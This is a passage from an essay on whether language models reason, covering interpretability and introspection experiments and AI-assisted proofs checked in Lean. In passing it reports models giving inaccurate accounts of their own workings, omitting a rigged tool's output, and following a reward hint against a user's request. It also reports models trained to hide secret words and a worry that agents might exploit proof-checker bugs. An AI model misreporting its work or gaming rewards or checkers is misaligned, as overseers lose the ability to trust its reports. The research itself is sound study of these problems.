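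These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, they included "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such representations the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the researchers while the work was in progress, and the study changed partly in response.

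This partly supports a link between reasoning and being able to give reasons, since the harder reasoning relied on representations that the model was disposed to put into words. But the link is weaker than the explainability requirement needs. A model disposed to say "Texas" may still be unable to say that its answer depends on Dallas being in Texas, and the automatic inferences still worked without the J-space. This division between harder reasoning and automatic inference resembles Boghossian's distinction between explicit reasoning and fast, automatic processing. The method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

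*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026) extends the Dallas experiment to models that process images as well as text. The questions include which administrative division contains the capital of the country whose flag is shown. To answer, a model has to get from the flag to the country, then to its capital, then to the division. In 40 cases, the researchers changed the representation of the country. This change excluded any components tied to the final answer, so that the researchers would not simply be inserting that answer. Changing the country alone could redirect the answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control. A model that had only linked the flag to the final answer should not respond in this way.

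### Recovering beliefs and reasons

All these methods find mainly concepts, such as "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". Premises and conclusions are propositions, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas", which, unlike concepts, can be true or false. Chalmers argues that identifying a system's concepts is not enough to understand it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition is not enough either, because a system could represent that an earthquake has happened as a belief, a goal or a supposition.

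He therefore proposes *thought logging*, a program that would list a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess computer, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He suggests starting from two ideas in philosophical theories of mental content. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, which researchers can test by probing. The other is that a state represents what the system uses it for, which they can test with interventions.

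The most useful extension for disputes about reasoning is *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. Researchers could then compare the reasons a model states with its actual reasons. In the cosine case, the log would link 0.8 to the user's answer of 4.

Like attribution scores, however, such links would show only that one thought depended on another, which is also true of associations.

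Present methods are far from producing a full log. Researchers usually have to decide in advance which proposition to look for and train a separate probe for it. Chalmers describes a partial advance by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The model pairs a name with a country by giving their representations matching values in a special part of its activations.

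That result bears on whether models have the sentence-like states that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. If a model can pair any name with any country, its states have parts that it can recombine, much like the words in a sentence. Chalmers also places active judgments in a network's activations and only standing beliefs in its weights, which counts against Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's argument from fixed weights.

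### Telling an inference from an association

There is also a town called Dallas in Georgia, which suggests a sharper experiment. If the prompt makes clear that it means this town and the model infers the answer, the "Georgia" features should become active, the "Texas" features should weaken, and the model should answer "Atlanta". The direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would still favour "Austin". Researchers could then suppress each route separately and see which one the answer depends on.

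A model might still have learned a separate link between each state and its capital, so a further test should use invented facts. The prompt could place an invented town in an invented country, name the country's capital, and then ask for the capital of the country that contains the town. If the model used a representation of the country to reach the answer, and used the same components for questions about real states, family relations and chemical compounds, that would be good evidence that it had learned a rule that applies across subjects. If each subject had its own components, or if the "Texas" features promoted "Austin" even when the question was about the state's largest city, association would be the better explanation.

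Boghossian's taking condition would be harder to test. Researchers would have to find an internal state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, suppress it without disturbing the model's representation of the premises, and show that the model then stops drawing the conclusion.

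## Whether a model can report its own workings

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than tracing its activations. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it. An account the model gives afterwards cannot have helped, and is useful only if it draws on what happened inside the network. This is possible because a transformer can still use the activations it computed for earlier words. But the model may instead write what people usually say when asked such a question.

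### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas diagram, shows two parallel routes. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to features for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to features for a sum ending in 5, a memorised fact about digits. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

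When the user then asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Barez and colleagues classify this account as incomplete because it leaves out the shortcuts. That seems too mild, since the account also includes a carry that did not appear in the tracing. The tracing may have missed a carry, but the two routes are enough to produce 95 without one.

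The mismatch is unsurprising, because nothing in the model's training made its description of addition agree with the way it adds. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, and it learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions.

The reply would meet Choi's standard for explanations, since anyone who carries the 1 will get 95, but it does not describe how the model itself reached that answer.

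The false account does not show that the model failed to reason. The same digit features were active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which required adding 36 to 1959 to get the year 1995. When researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. A step that works in both sums and citations is some evidence of a general procedure, even though the model misdescribes it.

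### When a report counts as access

A model's report must meet three criteria to show that the model has access to the grounds for its output. The report must be accurate. The state it describes must have caused it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. And it must not be something an outsider could have inferred just as well from the model's behaviour alone.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses similar criteria and gives examples of reports that fail them. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because its training taught it to, without examining anything inside itself. A model that researchers have made obsessed with a topic may notice the obsession after writing a few sentences, but anyone who read those sentences would notice it too. The account of carrying the 1 is inaccurate, and a schoolchild who had never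 seen the model could have given it.

The criterion about outsiders should take effort into account, because an outsider with unlimited time could work out a great deal from a model's behaviour. Song and colleagues, whom Lindsey quotes, propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Lindsey adds the stricter condition that the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey has no direct proof that any model meets the condition, but designed the experiments to make it unlikely that the models' reports arise this way.

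### Planting a concept

To test whether a model notices its own states, Lindsey planted some in it. For each of 50 random words, such as "dust" or "poetry", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered another prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

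A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so that it could not have detected the planted concept by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept.

The planted patterns did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, which suggests that planting did not simply make the model more inclined to say yes. The model also still detected 18% of planted concepts when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claimed to notice something only as an excuse to talk about the concept.

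The model failed most trials. In one, with "ocean" planted, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A denial is therefore weak evidence that no concept was planted. If half of all trials had a planted concept, and every failure was a denial, the probability of a planted concept after a denial would still be 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%.

The successful reports are accurate, the planted state caused them, and the model had not yet written any text from which an outsider could have inferred the concept. But no conclusion was based on the concept, and noticing that "dust" is active is a much smaller achievement than knowing that an answer depends on it.

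Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report the grounds for its output. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also planted "bread" in the activations from before the reply, the model more often answered that the word was intentional. Planting a random other word, or planting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answers about its intentions therefore drew partly on its earlier activations. The model also made up a reason for saying "bread", much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they had not chosen.

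### What the model detects

Later studies of models with public weights suggest that detecting a planted concept and naming it are separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Google's Gemma3-27B detects a planted concept. Some features promote the answer "No" by default. A planted concept activates many small signals in earlier layers, which together weaken those features. When the researchers returned the "No" features to their usual level but left the concept in place, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on later layers.

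This mechanism responds to disturbances in many directions, so it can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion because the wrong guesses of two large open models were unrelated in meaning to the planted concept. On this account, when a model names the concept correctly, it is because planting the concept made the model more likely to mention it. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

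A correct name produced in this way is accurate, and the planted state caused it. It fails only Lindsey's stricter condition, that the model recognise the concept before saying it. That condition seems right for a report of grounds, because someone who blurts out "bread" has not told anyone what their conclusion was based on, even if bread was the reason.

A model's ability to report its own workings depends heavily on training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported a planted concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been planted. After that training, the false alarms disappeared, but Gemma detected concepts planted at a moderate strength in only 10.8% of trials. The researchers suspected that the model had also learned to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to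 7.3%.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it reports. The researchers planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had been planted, although signs of detection appeared in its middle layers and faded towards the final ones. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits about which of nine concepts had been planted. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model performed well above chance but was far from reliable.

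### Describing how it weighs a choice

Knowing which considerations drove a decision, and how strongly, is much closer to knowing its grounds. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area.
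2. They gave each attribute a random weight *w* between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*₅*a*₅, where each *a* is the option's value on one attribute.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights the models were actually using.
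5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

The weights were random, so the models could not guess them using common sense. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not infer the weights from their own earlier choices, because none appeared in the conversation. The researchers then trained some of the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used, where 1 would be a perfect match.

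| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, so the reports are fairly accurate. They are about what the choices depended on.

It is less clear that the weights the model used caused its reports. Training on Macbeth's choices might have produced two separate tendencies, one to choose low ceilings and one to say that Macbeth likes them. The report would then match the choice without depending on it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether the models introspect. To settle the question, researchers could intervene in a model's activations to change the weight it gives to ceilings, and see whether its report changes too.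 Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which Lindsey describes. They made a model seek risks by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking.

An outsider could also find the weights by fitting a formula to enough choices, as the researchers did. The models may still meet Song and colleagues' standard, because they gave their reports without observing any choices.

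Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the best evidence that the models learned more than a list of facts. But common sense might help here, since a model will probably imagine that an ordinary flat buyer prefers more space, and an outsider could guess that too.

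### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles*, and one of their oracles identified a secret word that another model had been trained to hint at without saying.

An activation oracle can seem better at reporting another model's workings than it is. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Its answer would then show nothing about how the other model processed the text.

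Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. The first earns a higher reward the closer the second comes. The researchers measure success as

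1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the recreated one, *h̄* the average activation, and E the mean over many examples. Guessing the average every time would score 0 and perfect recreation 1. The scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions identified a basis for the answer that the model had left out, but an outsider who could solve the problem might have guessed the same.

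Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the score measures how well a description recreates the activation, not whether the description is true. A description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to recreate the activation. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the recreated activation. A description can therefore identify the right state and still be wrong about what that state does.

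Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence for this worry in the autoencoders' descriptions, which made false claims about the text at a substantial rate. That rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the text are also easier to check than the descriptions' other claims.

Interventions can provide the missing test. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description of its activation to mention a mouse, recreated an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, the model had seen a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but note that it might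 represent the instructions rather than be a belief about rewards. That difference matters little to the question of grounds, because the choice depended on the information about rewards either way.

Two later studies bear on what an outsider could know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a small Qwen model had to identify hidden attributes, such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions therefore gave it information it could not extract from the essay, although a better reader might have been able to. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models that were hiding a secret word with their original versions. Descriptions of the difference revealed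 the word in most cases, and the most informative activations came before the user's prompt. The hiding models did not have to write anything, so an outsider would have had no behaviour to observe.

### Who has to give the grounds

Whether these descriptions satisfy the explainability requirement depends on who must be able to give the grounds. If the reasoner itself must give them, a description from a separately trained copy does not count, just as a neurologist's report does not count as the patient's own. If anyone may give them, a description that has passed an intervention test would count.

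A model that reliably reported its own grounds would satisfy the stricter version, even if nobody could decipher its weights. Researchers would check its reports where they knew the facts, as with planted concepts and trained weights, but they would need evidence that the skill carries over before trusting its reports elsewhere. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between two options, which are much simpler than a mathematical proof.

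Such success would also be a problem for the explainability requirement. The extra training that raised the correlations to about 0.75 used examples of reports, not of choices. If the models went on choosing in the same way, the requirement implies that training them to describe their choices brought those choices closer to counting as reasoning. A defender of the requirement could accept this and say that reasoning is partly the ability to explain and defend one's conclusions.

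On the process view, the training in self-report only made it easier to find out how the models were choosing. Even a perfect report is only evidence of how a model reached its answer, and if the model truthfully reports that it had memorised the answer, that is evidence against reasoning.

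## Whether a checkable result makes the process irrelevant

A competent reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found, by going through the steps and seeing whether each one follows. The outcome of the check is the same whether a mathematician or a neural network produced the proof. AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before, so it may seem pointless to ask whether they found the proofs by reasoning.

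### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the distinction between the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because of experiments. Reichenbach's distinction puts the daydream in the context of discovery, which he left to psychology, and the experiments in the context of justification. Boghossian thinks others misapply this distinction to inference.

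The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced results that others could check without knowing how he had reached them. In 1913 he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Many were new and correct, though some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. Mathematicians later spent decades proving what he had written in his notebooks. Hardy reported that Ramanujan reached his results, right or wrong, by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, and could not give a coherent account of the process.

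Other people found the later proofs after Ramanujan's death, so the proofs justify his formulas but do not show what his own grounds were. If reasoners must be able to state their grounds, much of his best work was not reasoned. On the process view it may have been, since Hardy described his method as a mixture that included argument, and mere guesses at such intricate formulas would hardly ever be right.

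Hardy could inspect Ramanujan's results, but he usually could not see an argument for them or how Ramanujan had found them. Recent AI results differ in how much of the argument and the discovery process can be inspected.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His own best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid, a point away from the edges has twelve others at a distance of exactly 5: four along its row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. With the best choice of distance for each *n*, the number of pairs grows like

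*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of every arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The construction replaces the grid with points from much richer number systems called number fields.

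OpenAI released a proof, a companion paper by nine mathematicians and an abridged chain of thought. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought, but the company had published only a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the published proof was also a rewritten version. Mathematicians can therefore inspect the whole argument, but the public can see only an edited account of how the model reached it.

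Even so, the record contains things that the proof does not. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, quotes a passage in which the model wrote that the best arrangements might involve enormously complicated algebraic numbers, that this might be a source of counterexamples, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Another line may explain why the proof enlarges its number fields by repeated tripling, although doubling would have been slightly simpler. It mentions possible "nuisances" with doubling that disappear with tripling. The proof is valid whatever the reason for that choice, so reading the proof alone would not reveal the reason. The line is not conclusive either, since models often write steps that did not affect what they did.

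### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates to 1939. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. It says that if such a map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, it is reversible as a whole. The counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

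(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant of a map of this kind is nonzero wherever the map is locally reversible, and here it equals −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−¼, 0, 0), so that output doesn't determine a single input. At the second point, for example, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −½, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −¼.

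In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes verifying the counterexample as an extremely quick check of something that looks like a massive miracle. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must vanish, but a polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He therefore thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

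The post then explains why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and three different pairs can give the same cubic, such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), depending on which factor is the linear one. Close to any one pair, however, it is clear which root belongs to the linear factor, so multiplication is locally reversible after some adjustments. The counterexample is this multiplication written in other coordinates. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why suitable coordinates exist.

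This explanation came after the counterexample and does not show how the model found it. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of AI. He then works out how someone could have found it with elementary mathematics. Like the guesser's later division, this shows a possible route to the answer but is not evidence that anyone took it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained to Fortune (2026) that current models supply the "how" without the "why". By "why" he meant an explanation of why the result is true, which mathematicians may find without ever learning how the model reached it.

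### What a proof checker verifies

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. A formal proof that 391 is not prime might start from the statement that there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, both above 1, with *a* × *b* = 391. The proof supplies 17 and 23, and the checker confirms that both are above 1 and that their product is 391. The checker would confirm the same things if someone had guessed that 391 is not prime and typed in the numbers afterwards.

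Lean is a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, and a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof. But people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The version looks right, but it is false and so can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A slip that made a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because the kernel would then accept an empty proof. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

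In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code, which runs to 17 million lines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the proof passed four tests:

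1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The last test uses several checkers because any one might contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

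These tests establish that the theorem is true, but they do not help anyone understand why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks this proof last of three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them.

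| | Result | Argument | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan's formulas | Open | Mostly missing | He could not describe it |
| Unit distance disproof | Open | Open, and specialists can follow it | Edited summary of the chain of thought |
| Jacobian counterexample | Open | Open, and very short | Little beyond the use of Claude Fable 5 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Open | Open, but too long for anyone to read | Months of work by a mathematician with Claude |

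In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp and use. They argue that a problem is not really solved until there is a proof of both kinds. But this requirement applies to the argument, not to the system that produced it. If mathematicians eventually distil the 17 million lines into a readable book, the proof will become intelligible without any change to whatever Claude did in 2026.

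A machine-checked proof does not guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The machine check covered the theorem and its Lean proof, so an error in the written proof could have gone unnoticed.

### Retrieval, search and reasoning

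A valid proof used to be good evidence that its author had reasoned. De Toffoli and Duede point out that no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated formal proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. This leaves open whether a valid proof produced by a machine is also good evidence that the machine reasoned.

Retrieval is a poor explanation of the unit distance proof as a whole. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so a system that repeated the prevailing view would have said it was true. Kambhampati might say that the model stitched together existing parts, and Alon and colleagues document in detail that many of the parts were in the literature. But they also identify a new ingredient, letting the number fields grow without limit. This works only if the supply of suitable unit-length numbers outgrows several quantities that count against it.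 Someone who joined familiar passages without regard to what followed from what would almost certainly get this wrong. Human mathematicians also do much of their work by putting known results together so that each supplies what the next one needs.

A proof's validity, however, depends only on its text. If a program that typed characters at random happened to produce the same proof, the proof would be equally valid and would earn the same certificate. Reasoning must therefore involve more than producing a valid proof, much as Block's table machine suggests that it involves more than behaviour. The random program does little to weaken the proof as evidence of reasoning, because a blind search would have no realistic chance of finding even a one-page proof. There are about 10⁵⁰⁹⁷ ways to fill a page with 3,000 characters from a set of 50.

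A guided search is a more serious possibility. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the companion paper's contributors, could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, without deep insight, though he does not say that this happened. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by something like

2*ᵏ* + *t*,

where *k* is the number of bits of hints an expert would need and *t* is the time the expert would then take to reconstruct the proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2*ᵏ* possibilities, which means 1,024 attempts for 10 bits but about a trillion for 40. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints, such as "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". If so, patience could have replaced much of the insight.

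But patience could not have replaced the expert, because testing a hint means working out whether it leads anywhere, which in this case takes a long series of dependent steps in algebraic number theory. Searching is also compatible with reasoning. The factor-finder searched through the small primes, and the division still counts as reasoning.

Quanta Magazine notes that ordinary software often guides a model and verifies its output, as Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. A model that made loosely inspired guesses could then succeed because the software discarded the bad ones, and it might be more accurate to say that the whole system reasoned than that the model did. Bubeck says the model did not produce the unit distance proof this way, because it worked without Lean.

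Even if the model first had a hunch that Erdős's conjecture was false and wrote the proof as a rationalisation, it still had to find the proof. Similarly, the guesser in the prime-number example was reasoning when they later did the division. A long, new and valid proof is therefore strong evidence that whatever produced it was sensitive to what follows from what, but it does not show whether that sensitivity came from general rules, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, or from refined associations. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored ideas less efficiently than people do, but he allows that each written step may have a lot of additional thought behind it.

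### Diagnosis, policy and track records

An unreliable process can still be useful if a checker can verify its results. If a system's attempted proofs are correct only 1% of the time, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the checker will pick it out. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. This method does not work for medical diagnosis, because a doctor cannot give a patient hundreds of diagnoses and wait to see which one is correct.

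Unlike a valid proof, a well-supported diagnosis can be undermined by new facts. A good case for pneumonia, based on fever, cough and a shadow on the X-ray, may fail when someone mentions that the patient has just inhaled a peanut. New facts can undermine policy advice too. A memo in favour of a tax reform is less reliable if its author was determined to reach that conclusion, because the author may have left out contrary evidence. The same motive doesn't weaken a proof, since every premise it needs is on the page. To judge the memo, readers need to know how its author reached the conclusion, including what the author considered and ignored. Mitchell's worry about answers that are right for the wrong reasons is therefore more pressing in medicine and policy than in mathematics.

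A good track record can partly replace reasons. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. She told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, "but they seem to work". Biologists have grounds for trusting it because the organisers of a regular contest test predictions against structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A long record of success on such tests can be strong evidence of reliability. A system that errs in 1% of cases has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, so a system that does so probably has a lower error rate.

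The calculation is valid only if new cases resemble the old ones. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one program learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used this pattern could have been very accurate on such records, but a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers could see the danger because that program's rules were readable, and they could not have found it by counting correct predictions.

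Policy advice may have no useful track record. A government that reforms its taxes sees one outcome, perhaps years later, and never sees what would have happened without the reform. People then have to judge the advice by the reasons given for it, and by evidence that those reasons, rather than something unstated, produced it.

A record of correct results supports trust in a system without showing that the system reasons. People rely on a barometer because it has been right before, and nobody thinks it infers the weather. AlphaFold may do something closer to inference, but its score in the CASP protein structure prediction contest depends only on how accurate its predictions are.
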